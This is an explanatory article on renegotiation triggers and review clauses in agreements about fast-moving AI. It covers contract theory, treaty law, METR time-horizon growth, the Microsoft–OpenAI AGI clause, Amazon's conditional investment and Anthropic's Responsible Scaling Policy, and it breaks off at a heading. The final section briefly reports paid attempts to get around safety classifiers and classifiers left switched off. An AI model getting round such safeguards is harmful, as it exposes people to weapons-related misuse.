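# Renegotiation triggers and review clauses in agreements on fast-moving AI capabilities

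## How agreements provide for their own change

Renegotiation triggers and review clauses let an agreement change after the parties sign it. They appear in long-term supply contracts, union contracts, arms treaties and environmental treaties. Companies and governments now also write them into agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), because the signers don't know what the technology will be able to do two or three years later. For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

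A *trigger* is a stated event or measurement that changes the parties' rights or duties, or obliges them to act, when it occurs. The *decider* is the person or body with the power to declare that the trigger's condition has been met. A trigger *fires* when the decider makes that declaration and the stated consequence follows. The *default outcome* is what applies if the parties cannot agree or nobody acts. A *review clause* requires the parties to re-examine the agreement at set times, whether or not anything has happened.

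### Why nobody writes a complete contract

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each party must do in every possible future. Real contracts are never complete, because parties can't list events they haven't imagined, and describing the ones they have imagined takes time and legal fees. Some facts are also obvious to both parties but impossible to prove to a judge. A developer and its customer may both know that the latest model is far better at finding flaws in software, yet neither could prove on which day it crossed a threshold they had defined four years earlier.

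Parties to an agreement leave gaps and fill them by bargaining later. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore modelled how the prospect of later bargaining changes what people are willing to do at the start. The resulting difficulty is known as the hold-up problem. In a hypothetical case, an AI developer must spend $60 million adapting a model to one hospital chain's records. The adapted model is worth $100 million to the chain and nothing to anyone else. At an agreed price of $80 million, each side gains $20 million.

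If the chain can reopen the price after the developer has spent the $60 million, the two sides will bargain over the full $100 million, because the developer can't recover what it spent. If they split it evenly, the developer gets $50 million and loses $10 million on the project. The more bargaining power the chain has, the more the developer loses. A developer who expects this won't start, and a project with a net gain of $40 million never happens.

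A contract that nobody can reopen avoids the problem, but its terms can become outdated. If the chain pays the $80 million over eight years, and after two years an off-the-shelf model can do the same job for a tenth of the price, the chain will keep paying $10 million a year for something it could get for $1 million. Safety terms can become outdated too. A list of safeguards written for chatbots may leave out most of the safeguards that matter once the developer's models work on their own for days.

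Hart and Moore returned to this choice in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). They argue that a rigid contract can hold the parties to terms that no longer suit either of them, while a flexible one leaves room for each to feel short-changed by how the other uses the flexibility, and that a party who feels short-changed does the minimum the contract demands. Fast-moving technology probably makes both problems worse. Terms go out of date sooner, so the parties need to reopen them more often, and each reopening gives the stronger party a chance to extract concessions. An AI developer also tends to know first what its next model can do, which gives it a bargaining advantage.

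Governments face a similar problem, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A clause that provides for its own revision is one way to act early without locking in ineffective measures.

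### The devices

Drafters have five main devices. The table gives an example of each, along with what happens if everyone sits still.

| Device | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold trigger | The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) | The old duties go on |
| Scheduled review | Parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances assess its controls at least every four years | The existing controls stay |
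| Reopener: a right to restart bargaining on a named subject before the agreement expires | A union may reopen pay, and only pay, in the second year of a three-year contract | The old pay scale runs to the end |
| Sunset clause: a provision that ends an agreement, or part of it, on a fixed date unless the parties renew it | The 1991 START arms treaty had a term of 15 years unless the parties extended it | The agreement ends |
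| Withdrawal right | A state may leave the Paris Agreement on climate change on one year's notice | The agreement continues |

The right-hand column matters because it affects who benefits from delay. Under a sunset clause, delay helps whoever wants the agreement to end. Under the other four, it helps whoever likes the current terms, which gives that party a strong reason to prolong talks.

The devices also differ in how much risk of hold-up they create. The risk is greatest when a party can reopen the agreement at any time, because it can wait until the other has spent money it cannot recover and then demand better terms. Limiting the right to one subject and one date reduces the risk. A threshold trigger can reduce it further, provided that neither party controls the measurement.

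Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should allow the parties to relax a limit on AI development, and finds that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify. The things the parties care about, such as whether safety research has caught up, are hard to establish beyond dispute, and the things they can establish are often proxies. For example, a *compute threshold*, set in operations used in training, is a proxy for a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which something new becomes necessary.

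Finke rates a fixed end date high on verifiability and low on accuracy, since the date arrives whether or not the risk has gone away. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can also spend the last months preparing to advance quickly once they do. A right to withdraw after "extraordinary events", common in arms treaties, scores low on both but leaves states the most freedom. Finke surveyed the exit terms of a group of treaties on weapons, climate and ozone, and none named a condition that would end the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their drafters had mainly provided for states that wanted to leave early.

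### When the text is silent

If an agreement contains none of these devices, the law may still supply a *change-of-circumstances rule*, which lets a party revise or leave the agreement when its basis has changed fundamentally. The legal rule is hard to use. Parties can also write such a rule into their agreement.

For treaties the rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). All the parties together can end a treaty at any time (Article 54). If a treaty has no exit clause, a single state has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it (Article 56). Beyond that there is Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. A state that relies on it must show all of the following:

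- the change is fundamental, measured against the circumstances when the parties concluded the treaty;
- the parties did not foresee it;
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain.

A state cannot invoke Article 62 against a treaty that fixes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change in circumstances. If its claim succeeds, it can leave or suspend the treaty, but Article 62 doesn't give anyone the power to rewrite the terms.

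Finke suggests that a treaty limiting AI might meet these conditions if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful because negotiators could foresee this possibility, as Finke does in recommending a withdrawal clause largely because of it.

The International Court of Justice applied the rule on fundamental change of circumstances strictly in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended work in 1989, amid protests over the environmental damage, and gave notice in May 1992 to end the treaty. It argued, among other things, that circumstances had fundamentally changed because the communist order in which the two states had planned the project was gone, the project had become less profitable, and environmental knowledge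 and law had developed.

The Court rejected all of these arguments. It held that political conditions were not linked closely enough to the treaty's purpose to be an essential basis of consent. Profits might have shrunk, but not enough to radically transform the parties' obligations. The Court did not accept that new environmental knowledge was completely unforeseen, and it noted that three articles of the treaty already allowed the parties to take such developments into account.

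The Court's reasoning on the environment matters most for AI. A review clause shows that the parties expected change, so if one of them later pleads unforeseen change, the other will probably cite the clause against it. The Court added that the plea is limited to exceptional cases because treaties need to be stable. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a legal note on leaving a treaty that protects energy investments, gives the same reading. (The term "sunset clause" has a different meaning in that treaty, where it protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.) In the Danube case, the Court held that the 1977 treaty was still in force and told the two sides to negotiate. Slovakia, which had replaced Czechoslovakia as a party, returned within a year to ask for a further judgment.

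The procedure is slow as well. Under Articles 65 and 66 of the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to get out of a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If another state objects, the parties have 12 months to find a solution, after which any of them can call for conciliation. Appointing the five conciliators can take about four months, and their report another 12. The report can therefore come about 28 months after the objection, and it is not binding.

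Commercial law is more generous, at least on paper, usually under the name of hardship. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works on private law, defines hardship in Article 6.2.2 of its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*. Events must have fundamentally altered the balance of the contract, either by raising the cost of a party's performance or by lowering the value of what it receives. The events must have happened, or become known to the disadvantaged party, after signing. They must also have been beyond that party's control, and it must not have accepted the risk of them or been reasonably able to take them into account. There is no settled threshold for a fundamental change. The official comment of 1994 suggested that a change amounting to 50% of the cost or value would probably be enough, but later editions dropped the figure.

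Under Article 6.2.3, the disadvantaged party may ask for renegotiation, but it must do so without undue delay, give reasons, and keep performing in the meantime. If talks fail within a reasonable time, either side can go to court, and a court that finds hardship may end the contract or adapt it to restore the balance. These principles apply to most contracts only if the parties choose them or an arbitrator turns to them.

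The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) offers a ready-made clause, the ICC Hardship Clause of 2020, that parties can copy into their contracts. It applies when an event outside a party's reasonable control makes performance excessively onerous, and that party could not reasonably have taken the event into account when signing or have avoided or overcome it since. The parties must then negotiate new terms. When they sign, they also choose what happens if negotiation fails, which many drafters forget to specify. The clause offers three options: the party in hardship may terminate the contract; either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt or end it; or either party may ask a judge or arbitrator only to end it.

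The law's fallback rules are meant for surprises, so they may not help a company hurt by fast progress in AI, which is no longer surprising. The hospital chain with its overpriced model could argue that the value of what it receives has collapsed. It would find it much harder to argue that it could not have taken rapid progress into account, since newspapers report it every week.

### Five questions and five results

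That leaves the clauses parties write themselves. The same five questions apply to each, whether the parties are two companies or fifty states. The first is what the clause measures, which could be an event, a test score, an amount of computing power or a date. These differ in how easily they can be disputed. The second is who decides whether the trigger has fired. If it is the party that stands to lose, the clause depends on that party's good faith. The third is whether the decision changes the parties' rights or only obliges them to meet. The fourth is what the default outcome is, and the fifth is what happened when events tested the clause.

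Answers to the last question fall into five groups. A clause might, for example, require a developer to tighten its security once a model passes a certain hacking test.

- Fired in time: the decider declares the test passed, and the developer tightens security before it releases the model.
- Fired late: the same thing happens, months after release.
- Fired without effect: the developer does what the clause literally demands, perhaps filing a security plan, and its conduct stays as it was.
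- Rewritten before it could fire: while models are closing in on the pass mark, somebody raises the mark or deletes the clause.
- Never fired: no declaration ever comes.

Rewriting a threshold can be done in good faith. If the threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, a sensible review would change it. It helps to check whether the new version still requires something at the point where the old one would have been triggered.

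"Never fired" needs the most care because it covers two very different situations. If models pass the hacking test and the decider says nothing, the clause has failed. If no model ever comes near passing, the clause is untested, and the fact that it never fired is no evidence that it works. Similarly, no state has ever used its right to withdraw from the Biological Weapons Convention, as Finke notes, so the convention's history can't show how a withdrawal would go. Telling the two situations apart requires evidence, from a source other than the decider, about whether the condition was met.

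### What a review interval means in AI

One starting point for deciding how often to review an AI agreement is the rate at which capabilities are improving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

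Task length is measured in human working time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. They then fit a curve for each model that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours.

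If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table shows this growth for a model with a one-hour horizon on the day the parties sign.

| Time until review | Growth | Task length at the review |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | about 3-fold | 3 hours |
| One year | about 10-fold | 10 hours |
| Two years | about 100-fold | 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks |
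| Four years | about 10,000-fold | 10,000 hours, or roughly five working years |

This is arithmetic on a trend in largely software tasks, not a forecast that the bottom row will come true. Parties who agree to review their terms every two years are assuming either that terms written for hour-long tasks will still work for tasks a hundred times as long, or that the trend will break. By the same formula, parties who want a review after each fourfold increase need one about every seven months. The Vienna Convention's 28 months from an objection to a non-binding report would span about 200-fold growth.

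The 3.6-month doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put a year's growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizon estimates were less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That equals a little over four months of growth at the current pace, so a trigger set at a fixed horizon could fire four months early or late through measurement error alone. A review interval depends only on the growth rate, which is the more reliable estimate.

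Triggers of this kind can also be set above the range that can be measured reliably. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Parties to an agreement with a 40-hour trigger could not have relied on those measurements to tell whether the trigger had been met.

The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

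A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds a recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that it may not be general. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October. The table therefore probably overstates how fast capabilities are changing for an agreement about staffing or prices in ordinary office work. It is more accurate for an agreement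 about automated hacking or AI research, since METR measures those kinds of task.

The pace of AI progress has changed before. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, METR's figure still implied tenfold annual growth. At threefold a year, time horizons would grow about 81-fold between reviews held every four years. If parties chose that interval in 2023 and never revisited it, growth at the current rate would be 10,000-fold between reviews.

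## Microsoft and OpenAI: the clause on artificial general intelligence

An agreement can use a capability, rather than a date, as its trigger. Microsoft and OpenAI did this in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received a commercial licence to its technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) and anything that came after it. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies".

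### The 2019 contract

Microsoft and OpenAI kept the contract confidential for almost seven years. It became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission, with Microsoft as a co-defendant. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (techyes, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI also pledged to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that gets close to AGI first.

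That phrase describes an ambition in a charter, but it would settle very few disputes over a contract. It doesn't specify whether the system must outperform the average worker or the best one, or whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages. It is also unclear whether a system would count if it could do the work but nobody had yet used it to do so.

Because the definition was so loose, who applied it mattered more than how it was worded, and it was up to OpenAI's own board to decide whether AGI had been reached. If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would have lost access to future models, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents from the Musk case.

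Microsoft accepted this because it didn't expect the clause to matter. The Information reported that its executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft also secured a veto over "Major Decisions", including any change to OpenAI's corporate structure. The partnership agreement required investors to approve these decisions and counted votes by money contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. The veto didn't depend on AI capabilities, and in 2025 it proved at least as useful as the AGI clause.

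### A test in dollars

In 2023 Microsoft committed another $10 billion, and a new agreement set a profit threshold for the AGI trigger. The companies never published it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could earn its earliest investors, including Microsoft, the maximum profits their contracts allowed, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI was then a "capped-profit" company, which limited each investor's return. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit figure as an addition to the old definition, so a system would have had to meet both. Microsoft reportedly also had the right to contest a declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI.

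An accountant can check profits, whereas no one could check whether a system met the 2019 definition. But the reported wording concerns the ability to generate profits, so the parties could still have disputed a forecast. Profit is also a poor proxy for capability. If several labs had systems that could do most human work, competition might push prices so low that none of them earned $100 billion. A company could also earn that much from an excellent chatbot with advertising, without having such a system.

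The profit threshold for AGI may also have been rising. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. GeekWire reported from the trial that, according to a footnote, the return would grow by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. If that growth reflected a rising cap on profits, and the AGI test was tied to the cap, the threshold would also rise by 20% a year without renegotiation.

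Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. One source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. In 2025 the same outlet reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless OpenAI's board declared AGI. The later account is probably right, because when OpenAI listed what had changed in October 2025, it included the extension of Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI.

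### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind its capped-profit structure, for which it needed Microsoft's approval. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company's 2019 approval rights covered the conversion. OpenAI was also short of time, because a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025.

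So each company faced a hold-up problem. Microsoft could block the financing by refusing consent. OpenAI could declare AGI after Microsoft had spent billions it couldn't recover and built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the investment had been a "one-way door" and had meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

In mid-2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to a summary by OODA Loop. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Both men also dismissed the concept in public. According to The Decoder, Nadella had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone, and Altman said in August that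 AGI was "not a super useful term".

OpenAI's researchers had meanwhile made a declaration of AGI harder to defend. A confidential OpenAI paper set out five levels of general AI, and TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* describes the paper as a source of friction with Microsoft. This may be because a contract that depends on AGI needs a single threshold, and a five-level scale has several. If OpenAI had declared AGI while its own paper placed its models at a middle level, Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute the declaration. OpenAI had also written publicly in March that it no longer saw AGI as one discontinuous moment.

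The threat of a declaration was not very credible if the $100 billion test applied as reported, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. A declaration would almost certainly have ended in court, and it would have antagonised Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed within months. But even a small chance of losing the models behind its main AI products gave Microsoft reason to make concessions to remove the clause. The clause therefore gave OpenAI bargaining power even though it had never been invoked.

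### The October 2025 revision

The companies signed a memorandum of understanding in September and closed the deal on 28 October 2025. Microsoft consented to the conversion and received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Valuation had been a central issue in the talks. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion.

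The renegotiated agreement kept the AGI trigger but changed who decides whether AGI has been reached and weakened the consequences. The table lists the terms that depended on the trigger, as OpenAI (2025) announced them.

| Subject | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has an exclusive licence | Microsoft keeps its rights through 2032, including to models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but loses exclusivity |
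| Research methods | Microsoft has access through 2030 at the latest | Access ends |
| Access to OpenAI's models through an API, the interface that lets other software call them | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Azure loses its exclusivity |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue | The arrangement ends |
| AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | Compute thresholds apply, set far above the largest training systems of the day | The thresholds lapse |

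Under the new procedure, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself, but under OpenAI's wording the panel could have acted only after OpenAI did. The announcement named no members, gave no method for choosing them, and set no deadline for a verdict. A deadline would have mattered because the compute thresholds were to last until OpenAI *declared* AGI, while the research rights and the revenue share lasted until the panel *verified* it. The exclusive licence ran "until" AGI, without specifying declaration or verification. The contract may be more precise than the announcement, but if it isn't, a panel that deliberated for a year would have left the companies arguing over which rules applied in the meantime.

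Research rights meant access to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing its systems and to models meant only for research or internal use. They did not include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft would keep its rights to all of these. Because research rights covered internal models, OpenAI could apparently have withheld its strongest system from Microsoft after verification by never releasing it, despite the promise of rights through 2032.

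The research rights would end on a set date even if AGI was never confirmed, so their expiry didn't depend entirely on anyone's judgement. The revenue share had no such date, and OpenAI would keep paying until it declared AGI and the panel agreed. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

Most of the other terms exchanged money for fewer restrictions. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, along with any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware. Both companies gained more freedom to work with others, and Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft had "extracted significant concessions". Microsoft's veto was probably the reason for many of them. In return, OpenAI could offer to weaken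 the AGI clause, which gave Microsoft something of value without requiring OpenAI to hand over cash or more shares.

### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, and that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence (OpenAI, 2026). However, the restructuring had abolished the caps on Microsoft's returns, and the 2023 test was reportedly based on investors' capped profits. If that test still applied, the panel would have been measuring OpenAI against caps that had partly been removed. Neither company published the definition, so outsiders could not check whether it did.

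The same statement made a distinction that led to the next dispute. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, in which a program sends a request, gets an answer and the connection ends. Amazon and OpenAI were building a "stateful" product, which keeps memory and context from one request to the next. The October announcement had distinguished API products, which had to run on Azure, from all other products, and a stateful service running on OpenAI's models could plausibly be classed as either. Microsoft said publicly that the companies' agreements had always contemplated collaborations like Amazon's, but the Financial Times reported that it privately considered legal action.

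The companies settled the matter with another revision on 27 April. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but without exclusivity, and OpenAI could now sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* put that share at 20%. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at an unchanged percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap that The Information later reported as $38 billion.

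Willison concluded from those last words that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge and The Decoder read the deal the same way. That conclusion holds for the most commercially important terms. Exclusivity was already gone, so AGI could no longer end it, and fixed dates now governed both the licence and the payments. The terms Willison quotes don't mention research rights, so part of the trigger may still apply to them.

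In effect the companies replaced a capability trigger with a calendar and a spending cap, which in Finke's terms gave up accuracy for verifiability.

### Failure or leverage

The stronger case is that the clause failed. It was supposed to take effect at a certain level of capability, but the parties stripped out its consequences as they came to think that level was near. Altman came close to giving this as the reason. Asked on the day of the Amazon announcement whether OpenAI's new deals had AGI terms like Microsoft's, he told CNBC in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026) that AGI now looked "like a near term thing", so OpenAI wasn't making new deals that stopped when it arrived. Such a term is much harder for investors to accept once they can imagine AGI arriving by a particular date.

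Of the five results, this case fits "rewritten before it could fire", at least after April. Under the October version, the old trigger would still have ended OpenAI's revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusivity. Under the April terms on models and payments, nothing would have changed even if every expert had agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

It doesn't follow that OpenAI had met the condition and kept quiet about it. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion and it was making losses, so by any ordinary accounting it was far from meeting the $100 billion test. Whether its systems had the ability to earn that much is a matter of opinion. No outside body was responsible for checking whether the 2019 definition had been met until the panel was introduced, and the panel arrangement lasted six months.

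Saying that the clause worked by forcing two renegotiations gives it too much credit. The 2025 talks began because OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed Microsoft's consent. The clause then became one of the main things to bargain over, and both sides treated it as very valuable. The Information reported that the immediate cause of the 2026 renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud. The two companies seem to have dropped the AGI terms while disputing where OpenAI could host its products.

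Whether that counts as success depends on whom the clause was meant to benefit. It worked as a source of bargaining power for OpenAI, since Microsoft gave up exclusivity and other restrictions as the trigger was weakened and then removed. If the purpose was to keep AGI out of a single company's commercial control, the clause was a weak protection because the two parties could delete it whenever they both wanted to. The public had no part in the negotiations, and OpenAI's non-profit parent, which controlled the company that signed, allowed both revisions. A trigger meant to protect outsiders would have to require an outsider's consent before the parties could change it.

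### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

The Amazon investment also contained a trigger, but it would release money, whereas Microsoft's would have ended rights. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), includes the agreement on the $35 billion.

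Two events could oblige Amazon to buy all the remaining shares. One was a stock market listing by OpenAI. Amazon would then have to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement, whichever came later. The other was a "Mandatory Funding Event", which would start a sequence with very short deadlines:

1. The event occurs, and OpenAI has two business days to notify Amazon.
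2. Amazon has five business days from receiving the notice to buy every remaining share.
3. If OpenAI gives notice late, Amazon gets an extra day for each day of delay but still has to pay.

In the public version, Amazon redacted the definition of the event, the "Specified Events" that could delay or end the commitment, and what counts as a material breach. GeekWire noted speculation that the hidden milestone was AGI and took Altman's remark to CNBC as a sign that it wasn't. The remark doesn't settle the question, because Altman ruled out deals that stop at AGI, while this trigger would have started a payment.

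This is drafted more carefully than Microsoft's clause. Each step has a deadline, and if one side refuses to perform, the other can ask a Delaware court to order it to. Amazon's parent company guaranteed the payment. The terms also state that the commitment would lapse by default at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' collaboration agreement ended. Outsiders can't assess how good the hidden definition was.

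Under a third route, which turned out to be the one that mattered, Amazon could buy any or all of the shares at any time at the February price.

Amazon has paid the whole $50 billion. It invested the first $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). A filing on 31 July reported the investment complete, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the remaining $35 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) points out that OpenAI hadn't gone public and that the filing doesn't identify any milestone that released the money.

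Probably no milestone triggered Amazon's payment. The Financial Times reported on 1 August that Amazon had chosen to pay early and that neither condition, which it described as a listing or a major technical breakthrough in AI, had been met. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, by the Chinese financial journalist 张, relays the newspaper's account, which attributes the timing to the April deal with Microsoft. Amazon agreed to put in the full amount once that deal removed the risk that selling OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud would breach Microsoft's contract. The payments fit this account, because a Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within days, but it bought them in two parts, in different quarters.

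## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without any outsider's consent, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could delete the AGI clause only by agreement. The RSP is a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy in which a developer links capability thresholds to safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since followed.

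### The 2023 design

Anthropic built the policy out of *if-then commitments*, which are promises to apply a named safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a named capability threshold. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons, and it required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

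The procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic tests its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) has grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.
2. It sets a warning level about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the point of danger.
3. When a model reaches the warning level, Anthropic puts the next level's safeguards in place.
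4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it pauses training and deployment until they are.

The sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, so a model just under the warning level at one test would still be short of the danger point at the next. But this only works if someone can say how far away the danger point is, and in October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because the science of testing couldn't support it.

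On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in that first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, didn't design its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and ran some other tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one had forced teams to rush. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons would grow about threefold in six months, compared with 1.8-fold in three.

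Anthropic makes the decisions at every step under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose governance rules resemble the earlier ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, make the final judgement on risk and propose changes to the policy. The board approves changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members and exists to protect the company's public mission, but the board doesn't need the Trust's agreement. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

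The promise to pause also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund point out that in the 2023 version it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version, set out in a footnote, was much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. (OpenAI's framework has a comparable provision.) For its last 16 months, the promise therefore depended on what rivals did.

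### The third level takes effect

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards in place. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold.

The evidence was ambiguous. In one trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as people who had only the internet. That is a substantial effect on a written plan, but it doesn't show that the model would help someone acquire a weapon. Anthropic (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally in the post announcing version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high.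 Laboratory studies with real materials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the results arrived, and those results were ambiguous too.

Anthropic could act on ambiguous evidence because, since October 2024, its policy had required safeguards unless there was an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. If the trigger had required proof of danger, Anthropic would probably still have been waiting for the laboratory results.

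The main change for users was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block material on chemical and biological weapons. Vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. It tightened the security of its model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic later described the cost to the company as reasonable.

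This is a clear case of a trigger that fired in time. Anthropic says its teams built the safeguards faster because the policy made them a condition of launch. Keeping them on everywhere was harder. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

### The edit eight days before

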